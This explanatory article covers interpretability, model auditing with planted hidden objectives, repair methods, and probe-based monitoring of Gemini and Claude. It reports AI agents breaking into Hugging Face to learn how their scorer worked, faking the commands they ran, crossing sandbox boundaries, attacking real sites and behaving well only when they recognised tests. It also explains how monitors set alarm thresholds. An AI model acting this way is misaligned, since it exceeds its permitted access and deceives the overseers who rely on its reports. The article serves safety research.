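The retest used simulated versions of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In a separate set of coding tasks that no model could finish without crossing a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in 0%. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the retest doesn't show how they would behave on the real internet. The models also differ in many ways besides the boundary tasks, so the retest doesn't isolate the effect of that repair.

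### The Hugging Face inquiry had only text

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the break-in at Hugging Face. Its main sources are about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw written reasoning and a dump of more than 70,000 messages and files from a board that the agents used to coordinate. METR could not query the internal model that was mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. So METR couldn't restart the model from an edited transcript, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or read its activations.

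The text still explained a good deal. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they wrote openly about ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had said this to one another, so discovering it didn't require an NLA.

Text can also mislead investigators. Some agents had learned to make it look as though they had run a different command from the real one. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, though all the ones METR found were small tests. Activations might not solve this, because investigators usually obtain them by running a saved transcript through the model again. METR also had so much text that it had to rely on AI agents to read it, and one of them described a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that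 it was malicious or deceptive.

The investigation did not look for a cause in training, which was outside its agreed scope. It took six days on OpenAI's premises, whereas METR has said a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR's agreement to investigate the Claude incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

An Anthropic experiment offers one clue about the cause. The company deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that a model could cheat on, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Anthropic, this version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Rewarding cheating can evidently produce this kind of behaviour, but establishing whether it did so at OpenAI would require evidence about OpenAI's training.

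### Choosing a repair

Repairs differ in when a developer has to make them and in how much the developer has to understand first.

| Repair | When | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Any time | What the model should do |
| Correct the data or tasks | Before or during training | Which examples teach the fault |
| Fine-tune on good examples | After training | What good answers look like |
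| Remove a feature | During or after training | Which features carry the fault |
| Steer along a direction | While the model runs | A direction that controls the behaviour |
| Add a persona vector | During training | Which trait the training might cause |
| Edit weights | After training | What to change and which layer to edit |

Only the last four use the model's internals. To be worth the effort, they should work better than the first three, or work in cases where the first three can't.

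Changing the prompt is often effective. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. When Anthropic reran that transcript, the model engaged with the real site in about 69% of runs. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firm note in the user's turn cut it to zero. But a prompt's effect can fade. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when it had just read a reminder of the task's scope, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

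Correcting the training gets closer to the cause of a failure but takes more time and work. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. In April 2026, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use, for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken setups. It reinstated the flagged tasks only after they were fixed. Some faults still got through because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

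### Removing features and steering

Removing features works best on a fault like the loan model's, where a model relies on something it should ignore. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created such a fault by training a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so that the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced set of biographies, it got the profession right about 62% of the time. When the researchers inspected the features it used and removed those that seemed to concern gender, accuracy rose to about 88%. Retraining the classifier after the removal raised accuracy to about 93%, roughly what it would have achieved with balanced training data. The repair needed no balanced data, which is an advantage when such data don't exist. However, the underlying language model was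 very small, and a fault in choosing between two professions is much simpler than most faults in a chatbot.

Removing knowledge is harder. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make small models forget hazardous biology. Setting the relevant features to zero didn't work, but setting them to negative values did. Doing this to several features at once had side effects similar to or larger than those of an existing method that fine-tunes the weights.

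The most direct comparison of steering with prompting is *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues. They tried to make two Gemma models bring a given concept into their answers while still answering the question. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting averaged about 0.89, the best method that steers along one direction averaged 0.54, and steering with sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.17. The ranking may differ for repairs, because correcting a fault is a different task from making a model mention a concept. The scores still suggest that a developer should try a prompt first and keep the result as a baseline.

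Steering can also have unintended effects. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with features related to social bias. Moderate steering left the model's general abilities largely intact, but stronger steering damaged them. Even within the moderate range, steering with a feature related to gender bias also affected age bias.

### Using a direction during training

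A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a character trait, such as flattery. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (*Persona Vectors*, 2025) obtained one by instructing a model to show the trait, then to avoid it, and subtracting the average activations in the second case from those in the first. They then fine-tuned two open-weight models on data that tended to make them malicious, flattering or prone to making things up. The further fine-tuning moved the activations along a vector, the more strongly the finished model tended to show that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

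Steering the finished models away from the trait reduced it, but tended to lower their scores on a general knowledge test. The researchers got better results by steering *towards* the trait during fine-tuning and stopping afterwards. Suppose fine-tuning would otherwise shift the model by 2 along the "malicious" direction. If the developer adds that shift artificially, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it, and the shift disappears when the developer stops adding it. This method limited the trait and lowered general ability less than steering afterwards did, though it didn't always prevent the trait completely.

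Removing a direction during training can also work. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) blocked directions linked to undesired concepts while they fine-tuned models on insecure code. These models gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers as models fine-tuned without the blocking, and they did no worse at the training task.

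*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) offers a text-only alternative here too. The researchers added an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, then left it out when they used the model. This also reduced the broad misbehaviour that follows from training on insecure code. The reasoning is similar to that for persona vectors, because if the instruction already elicits the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it without the instruction. The method needs no access to activations, but the developer still has to know which trait to name.

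### Editing weights

Weight editing seems to follow naturally from a good diagnosis. If a developer knows where a model stores a false fact, it should be possible to correct the fact there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added noise to the subject's tokens until the model lost the answer. They then restored one internal state at a time to its original value:

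tracing effect = (probability of "Seattle" after restoring the state) − (probability with the noise alone)

If the probability is 5% with the noise and 45% after the restoration, the effect is 40 percentage points. The largest effects tended to come from feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Changing the weights of one such block to store a new fact made the model give that fact even when the prompt was reworded.

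A year later, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the tracing had helped. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect and the success of an edit at different layers. The two should be correlated if edits work best where facts are stored, but they found almost no relationship. Some layers were much better for editing than others, regardless of where tracing located the fact. Even in the variant of the task that suited tracing best, the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer alone.

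Tracing looks for the place where a failure arises, but an edit made elsewhere can still fix it. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit can override a fact before or after the place where the model normally retrieves it. In the loan model, a developer could set the −3 to zero, or leave it alone and add three points later for the same applicants. Both would raise the score to 6, so a successful repair would not show where the fault was.

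Later work found that some kinds of localization do help with editing. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, restricted their edits to the parts of a model that look up a fact, which they had identified by studying how recall works. These edits held up better than edits at places chosen by their effect on the output, both when the researchers changed the format of the question and when they tried to train the old fact back in. A developer therefore probably needs to know the mechanism to remove an old answer, but may not need to know it just to get a different one.

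Editing a fact in a model's weights can also leave related facts unchanged. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, but in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues found that weight edits often missed such consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored best. When Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli made many edits one after another in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), the models gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then deteriorated abruptly.

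Retesting a repaired model can only find damage that the testers thought to measure. In one experiment, Claude developed repairs for alignment failures, and Anthropic rejected a repair only if it harmed abilities from a limited set chosen in advance. The company acknowledges that the accepted repairs may have harmed other abilities, and it did not test whether the repairs' benefits would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

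## Whether internal descriptions help investigators find faults

When developers trace a real failure, they have no known correct answer to check their findings against. Anthropic's researchers found training data that would explain Claude's Russian replies, but they couldn't check whether they had missed a second cause. To score an investigation, researchers have to plant the fault themselves. They train a model to have a known defect, give it to people or programs that don't know what the defect is, and count how many find it. To test whether a tool helps, they give it to only some of the investigators and compare the two groups' success rates.

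### Planted bugs in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They tested saliency maps, or heat maps of the input, on four kinds of fault:

- The background of the training photographs gave away the right class.
- Some training photographs had the wrong label.
- Some of the model's layers had random weights.
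- The model received images unlike the ones it had trained on.

The maps could reveal the background fault, but they didn't reliably pick out the wrongly labelled photographs. One group of maps didn't depend on the weights in the model's upper layers, so it couldn't show that those weights were random.

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs, the model's predictions and the heat maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale. They relied mainly on the predictions and failed to identify defective models from the maps. A wrong prediction, such as labelling a beagle a poodle, is enough reason to reject a model without a map.

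The background test was also fairly easy, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues removed that advantage. Using dog photographs and X-rays, they marked the training images of one class with a small text tag, a stripe or a blur, so that the model learned to rely on the mark. Then they tested rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer, scores for how strongly the model responds to a chosen concept, and heat maps.

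An investigator who suspects that a model relies on the tag can add it to an image and check whether the heat map highlights it. Without that suspicion, the investigator has only ordinary images, on which a defective model's explanations may look much like a sound model's. None of the three kinds of explanation was effective when the investigator didn't already suspect the fault. The blur was especially hard to detect because it has no location for a map to highlight. Heat maps also suggested that a model relied on a planted mark when it didn't.

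Heat maps of the input reveal little about a model's internals, so these failures don't directly apply to features or natural language autoencoders (NLAs). But the failures do show that a fair test needs investigators who don't know the fault, and some models without faults to detect false alarms.

### A language model that exploits its grader

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a more complicated fault. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a person. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. The researchers wanted a chatbot that knowingly exploited these mistakes and hid that it was doing so.

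Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learned from text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford research paper. According to that paper, all reward models share 52 preferences. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, and others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

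The remaining five preferences, which the second stage had never rewarded, served as a check. The model acted on them too, so it had learned to do whatever it believed a reward model would like, not just a list of 47 habits.

Four teams who knew nothing about a model's hidden objective had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), prompts designed to expose the problem, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. Either the weights or the training data could have made the difference, since the fourth team had neither, although the result is often taken as evidence for white-box access. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in this earlier work depended crucially on the training data.

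### Agents in place of teams

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't take the same test twice. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore built a language-model agent to run the investigation (*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, 2025). The agent found the root cause in 13% of single runs. Combining the findings of many separate runs raised the success rate to 42%.

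The agent could find the cause with an SAE trained on the faulty model's own data, including the invented documents, but failed with one whose training text left those documents out. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the SAE may have worked as a complicated way of searching for documents that pointed to the cause. The agent's success is therefore not clear evidence that the SAE revealed what was happening inside the model.

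### The 2026 comparison

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with NLAs. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the planted objective. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original exercise. The investigator could always talk to the target, and in different runs it could also use an SAE, an NLA, or a search tool for some or all of the training data. They trained the SAE and the NLA on general text that didn't contain the invented documents.

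To win, the agent had to show that the target model *knew* it was exploiting errors in reward models. Reporting a behavior, such as putting chocolate in too many recipes, wasn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had first graded 22 of them by hand and adjusted Claude's instructions until its grades matched theirs.

| Training data the agent could search | With neither tool | Adding the SAE | Adding the NLA |
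|---|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable success | No reliable gain | Could find the root cause |
| Pretraining text only | Did well | No reliable gain | No gain |
| All of it, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data | Did worse than with pretraining text only | No reliable gain | Found the root cause more often |

When the agent succeeded without training data, it typically got the target to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate, and then ran the NLA over the answer. The explanations described the habit as a case of known reward-model bias, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

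Using the SAE, the agent found features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not a feature for reward-model bias, which connected the habits. An SAE has a fixed number of features, and training assigns them to concepts that come up often in its text. General text rarely discusses the biases of reward models, so the SAE had no clear feature for them.

Plain search did well because the researchers had planted the fault by writing documents about it, and those documents were still in the pretraining data. An agent that searched this data for "reward model" found the fictional Oxford paper almost immediately. Agents did worse when they could also search the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, because they expected misbehaviour to come from those later stages and spent most of their time searching there, a mistake that a human investigator might well make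 too.

### How much credit the NLA deserves

The NLA started as a copy of the faulty model, so it had already learned the contents of the Oxford paper, while the SAE had not. When the NLA's explanation mentioned reward-model bias, it might have decoded this from the activation, or the activation might have triggered something the NLA had learned in training. The distinction hardly matters to an auditor who only wants a lead, and an auditor of a real model would also start the NLA from that model. But it matters to anyone who treats the NLA's win as evidence that its explanations are faithful.

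The researchers also trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network often mentioned specific habits but not the bias behind them. Someone auditing a model with an unknown fault would have no earlier work to guide the choice of layer, and might have to train NLAs on several.

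Changing the grader's instructions may also have helped. The researchers thought the earlier version gave too little credit to reports that proved the model's awareness from its internals instead of its training data. The change is reasonable because either kind of evidence answers the question, but it makes it easier for the tool they were testing to win.

NLAs also didn't help the agents find significantly more of the planted habits, though they did help them trace a habit to its cause. Because every target in this test was faulty, the win rate doesn't measure how often an agent with an NLA would report a fault in a sound model, which was the weakness Adebayo and colleagues had found in heat maps.

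### Many planted behaviours

A tool that works on one planted fault may not work on others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Asking any of the models directly does not reveal its hidden behaviour.

The researchers gave an investigating agent different sets of tools and compared its success with each. The most effective tools used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts for the target model, a black-box method. Tools that read the target's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best without relying on them. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them in isolation, but didn't help the agent when it had to choose when to use them and interpret the results.

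The benchmark came out before Anthropic published NLAs, so it doesn't contradict the result in the previous comparison. It suggests that a developer who suspects a hidden behaviour should start by asking the model many varied questions.

### When more training makes an NLA less useful

Researchers can score faults other than planted secrets. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also tested NLAs on behaviors that the open-weight model Qwen3-8B shows without special training, and for which they could still establish the right answer.

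One of these tests checks whether an NLA's explanation can reveal why the model got a question wrong. The researchers showed the model 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a small black square marked the correct option, and in the last one it marked a wrong option. If the model answered the last question wrongly, the square might have misled it, or it might not have known the answer. Removing the square and asking again shows which, because an answer that changes must have depended on the square. Another language model then read the NLA's explanation at the last square and had to say whether the square had misled the model or the model hadn't known the answer.

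In another test, the researchers gave the model clerical tasks, such as looking up a licence, with a broken tool. They kept the cases where the model made up a result without saying so, then checked whether the NLA's explanations contained phrases like "mock license records". Results varied too much between training runs to compare NLA designs.

The researchers also ran two tests in which they planted information in the model. In one, the model had learned to keep a secret word. In the other, they added a concept's direction to the model's activations and looked for that concept in the explanation.

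Scores on every test they tracked rose sharply during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Between then and step 500 they diverged, even though the reconstructions kept getting better:

- The secret word and the injected concept kept becoming easier to find for most of the training.
- Scores on the misleading square stayed flat, as did those for guessing a blogger's age.
- The explanations became worse at showing which method the model had used on a maths problem, and at indicating when a book was written.

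Bazzani and Mossing suggest that where scores stayed flat, the activation may not contain the answer. Whether the square misled the model depends on what the model would have done without it, which the model has no obvious need to compute. They cite a study in which several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a problem for debugging, since developers often want to know whether a model would have done the same thing anyway.

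The scores fall for a different reason, which is that the NLA has a limited number of words and its reward depends only on reconstructing the activation. Quoting the text the model has just read may reconstruct the activation better than naming the maths trick the model is about to use, so quotations can replace mentions of the trick as training goes on. A developer who picks the NLA with the best reconstruction score may therefore pick one that is worse for auditing.

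### Changes that helped

The information an investigator wants may also be in a layer or position that the NLA doesn't read. For six of the secret words, the standard NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the one it was trained on. Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA that reads 28 layers at once, together with a weighted average of the activations at earlier positions.

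To reduce false claims in the NLA's explanations, a language model checked them against the text during the last 50 training steps, and the NLA gained reward for true claims and lost it for false ones. Claims about the text became much more accurate, with little harm to other scores except the one for injected concepts. But when this reward was used throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged, because a vague claim is hard to prove false. The checker could also judge only claims about the text, so true claims about the model's intentions earned no reward.

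The compute needed for long transcripts is another obstacle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and audits often involve much longer ones. One remedy is to average the activations over a stretch of text and explain the average, but this weakens brief signals. For example, a signal with strength 1 at one token and 0 at the next 15 has an average strength of 1/16. A signal with strength 1 at all 16 tokens keeps its full strength, while unrelated details that change from token to token partly cancel out.

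Averaging hid the secret word, which showed up mostly at the start of the assistant's turn. It made signs of fabrication easier to find because they ran through the whole invented passage, but only until the averaged stretch became longer than the passage. An investigator who doesn't yet know the fault can't tell which kind of signal to expect.

### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

Planting a fault in a model can leave traces that make it easier to find than a natural fault. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran models on random text before and after fine-tuning them on a narrow subject, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference revealed the subject even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. For example, a model fine-tuned on invented facts about a volcano would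 show traces of volcanoes in its activations while processing a recipe. When the researchers added the difference back to the model's activations, the model wrote text resembling the fine-tuning data.

The models examined included some trained to keep a secret word. Longer NLA training kept improving results on this sort of test. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. The target in the reward-model exercise may therefore be more realistic in this respect, since its invented documents were part of a larger body of text.

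*AuditBench* gives a second reason for caution. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour, and better training against confessing made auditing harder still. If the method of planting a fault changes the success rate this much, the success rate on planted faults is weak evidence of the rate on natural ones. Rankings of tools may be more reliable, but they would still overrate a tool that detects traces left by the planting.

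Exercises and natural faults can also differ in what counts as finding the cause. The reward-model exercise has one root cause, written in plain English in documents that an agent can search. Some natural faults are similar. For example, the mismatched pairs behind Claude's Russian replies were in the training data. But when Anthropic searched for the cause of Claude Mythos 5's break-ins, it found no single one, and no grader could have marked its report right or wrong.

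Tests like the misleading square are a useful compromise because the behaviour is the model's own, and removing the square shows whether the model would have answered differently. NLAs improved less on these tests than on planted secrets, as expected if planted secrets are unusually easy to read. The difference doesn't prove this, because determining whether an answer would have changed is also harder than identifying a secret word. These tests also cover only small faults, since deleting one character from a prompt can't establish whether a model has a long-term aim.

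### The case for complete understanding

The mixed results from these exercises have intensified a dispute about what the research is for. One aim is to reverse-engineer a network completely. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe this as the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds for every input.

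The best argument for a complete description is that nothing less can show that a fault is absent. An audit that finds no faults may have missed one. With the loan model, by contrast, anyone can read both terms of the formula and confirm that the postcode can't affect the score once the −3 is removed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Developers currently discover each one by trial and error. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model contains.

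In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In a preliminary check of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main function, often with smaller related ones. If that holds up, investigators may not need a separate dictionary to break a model into readable parts.

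In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this work important but thinks people got too excited about it. He points out that the 90% figure and an earlier figure of 1.7% measure different things. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) treats a breakthrough as a serious possibility but warns that Cammarata could be wrong, or could be right about the neurons but wrong about what follows.

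Knowing each part's job wouldn't be enough in any case, because an investigator also has to understand the connections. Suppose a model stores "Spanish" along the direction (1, 0) and "tax law" along (0.6, 0.8). A later neuron detects tax law by multiplying the matching numbers and adding them up:

- Tax law gives 0.6×0.6 + 0.8×0.8 = 1.
- Spanish gives 1×0.6 + 0×0.8 = 0.6.

Someone reading the weights would see a sizeable connection from "Spanish" to the tax-law neuron. But if the neuron activates only when its total input reaches 0.8, Spanish alone never activates it. The connection exists only because the two directions overlap, which is hard to avoid in a network with more concepts than dimensions. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights and define them as either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had found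 many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens, and suspected these were interference.

To study interference in a network that had learned from real text, Turner and colleagues trained a transformer with a single layer. Production models have dozens of layers, which suggests that a complete description of one is still far off. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers are doing this kind of work.

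### The case for judging methods by usefulness

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own. They now start from a practical problem, choose a task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They cite the original blind exercise as a good task because a team can't succeed at it without understanding something about the model.

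The team's best evidence is its own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately an SAE of a given sparsity could reconstruct a model's activations. The error fell, but the team couldn't say what a lower error made possible or how low it had to be. It learned more from tasks with a definite outcome. SAEs did poorly at making models forget things and mostly did poorly at helping classifiers handle unfamiliar data, but they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team concluded that someone who already knows what to study is better off collecting examples of it than using an SAE, and moved its effort elsewhere.

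In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved perfectly on alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better. The researchers made the tests informative again without needing to know how the model recognised them.

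Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that, with this approach, researchers who optimise too hard for a stand-in task will solve it without solving the problem it represents. A lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. Tests that use planted faults with readable traces are prone to this kind of misleading result.

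They describe ambitious work as one bet among several and don't call for an end to it, but they think an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere. More controversially, they want ambitious work to meet the same standard, by producing results on tasks instead of lower reconstruction errors. A supporter of complete understanding could reply that this standard is biased, because every exercise described here rewards an investigator for finding a fault and none rewards proving that a model has no others. That objection to the exercises is fair, but it is weaker because nobody has produced such a proof for a large model.

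Anthropic's interpretability team, which had pursued full understanding for longest, announced a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change more to demand for such work than to any failure of the old programme. Models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what had driven those decisions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so relying on the text alone is riskier. The team is keeping some basic research on how models think and generalise, at whatever level of detail proves useful.

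## Monitoring a model while it runs

A monitor has to check every conversation as it happens, while an auditor can spend days on one model. Attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders take too much time or computation to use on every request, but probes are fast and light enough. Google runs probes in public versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic has run them on Claude's traffic to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

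### From labelled examples to an alarm

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed its monitor, which checks only the user's prompt, not the model's answer. The team began with about 3,200 training prompts, some of them requests for help with an attack and others ordinary traffic. The training data also included harmless questions that resemble these requests, such as one asking how the 2017 breach at Equifax worked. Without such examples, a probe could learn to flag anything about computer security.

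Next, they chose a layer halfway through the model and saved its activations to disk so that they could try many probe designs without running Gemini again. Saving activations from every layer would have taken many times the storage.

A prompt has one activation per token, so a probe produces a score for every token. The developer has to pool these into one score for the whole prompt. Averaging them is the simplest way, but it works badly on long prompts.

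The pooled score becomes an alarm when it passes a threshold. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold on separate data by minimising a weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. Leaving out the last of these:

weighted error = (5 × share of attacks missed + 50 × share of ordinary prompts flagged) ÷ 55

Suppose a developer picks the threshold with the lowest weighted error, giving missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms a weight of 50. A low threshold that misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary prompts has an error of (5 × 10% + 50 × 1%)/55, or 1.8%. A higher threshold that misses 15% and flags 0.2% has an error of (5 × 15% + 50 × 0.2%)/55, or 1.5%, so the developer would choose it even though it lets more attacks through.

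Finally, the developer decides what happens to a flagged prompt. The system can refuse it, pass it to a slower and more accurate classifier, or send it to a person. Human review is usually the slowest, so it makes sense to filter out as many false alarms as possible first.

### Why reusing activations is cheap

A language model computes activations to produce each token and normally discards them afterwards. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B multiplies the 4,096 numbers in an activation by 4,096 weights. The model uses roughly eight billion weights for the same token, so the probe adds about one part in two million to the computation.

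Copying the activations out of the model also adds little delay. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured the extra delay on a seven-billion-parameter model. It was too small to detect when the model handled one request at a time, and was 0.067% when it handled eight together.

A separate language model used as a classifier must process the whole conversation itself. In the 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's inputs with Claude 3.5 Haiku would add about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them about biological weapons. Their better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier costing 2% as much as the main model. They estimated that the cheapest of these probes would cost about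 0.1% as much as the main model, but this figure is only illustrative because the true costs are confidential.

They also costed a two-stage system, in which a cheap classifier passes a fraction f of harmless inputs on to an expensive one:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

If the probe adds 0.1% to the model's compute, the second classifier adds 25% for each input it checks, and 5% of inputs reach it, the average total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35%.

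Only someone with white-box access to the running model can make these savings. A company that builds its product on another developer's closed model would have to pay for a separate classifier. A probe also fits only the model it was trained on, so a developer has to check it, and probably retrain it, whenever the model changes.

### One hundred harmful conversations in a million

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts if harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. It would then flag 90 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones.

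- True alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about 8% of the 1,090 alerts concern a harmful conversation. Reviewing all the alerts at five minutes each would take about 91 hours.

Better detection would hardly raise the share of alerts that are correct, which would be only 9% even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful conversations. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make nearly half the alerts correct, with 90 true alerts and about 100 false ones. This is why Kramár and colleagues gave so much weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

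A second check can have a similar effect. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones:

- True alerts: 90 × 0.95 ≈ 86
- False alerts: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20

About 81% of the remaining alerts are right, and reviewing them takes about nine hours, but the system now misses about 14 harmful conversations instead of 10.

The 2% may be optimistic, because the only harmless conversations that reach the second check are those the first check wrongly flagged, and these are likely to be harder than average to classify. If the second check also flagged 20% of them, 200 false alerts would remain and only 30% of all alerts would be correct. The second check is therefore most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first.

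### The long-prompt problem in Gemini

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a few of them. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of pooling the scores:

- A mean probe averages the scores of all tokens.
- A moving-average probe goes through the text in order, averages each new score with the running average so far, and keeps the highest value it reaches.
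- An attention probe takes a weighted average, using weights that it learns to compute from the activations.
- A MultiMax probe has several scoring units. It takes the highest-scoring token for each unit and adds up the results.
- A rolling attention probe takes a weighted average within every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest.

The last three first pass each activation through a small neural network, which lets them pick up patterns that a linear probe can't.

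A hypothetical example shows how pooling changes the result. Suppose one prompt contains a request for an attack, spread over ten neighbouring tokens that score 5 each, and a harmless prompt contains one stray token that also scores 5. All other tokens score −1, and the alarm goes off when the pooled score is above 0. The attention probe gives each token that scores 5 fifty times the weight of a token that scores −1.

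| Pooling | Attack in 1,000 tokens | Attack in 100,000 tokens | Harmless, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Attention | 1.01 | −0.97 | −0.71 |
| Highest token | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Highest plain average of ten | 5 | 5 | −0.4 |

The mean probe misses both attacks. The attention probe catches the short one, but in the longer prompt the harmless tokens together outweigh the attack despite their low individual weights. Using only the highest-scoring token catches both attacks but also flags the harmless prompt, and longer harmless prompts are more likely to contain a stray high-scoring token. In these examples, averaging over ten neighbouring tokens catches both attacks without flagging the harmless prompt.

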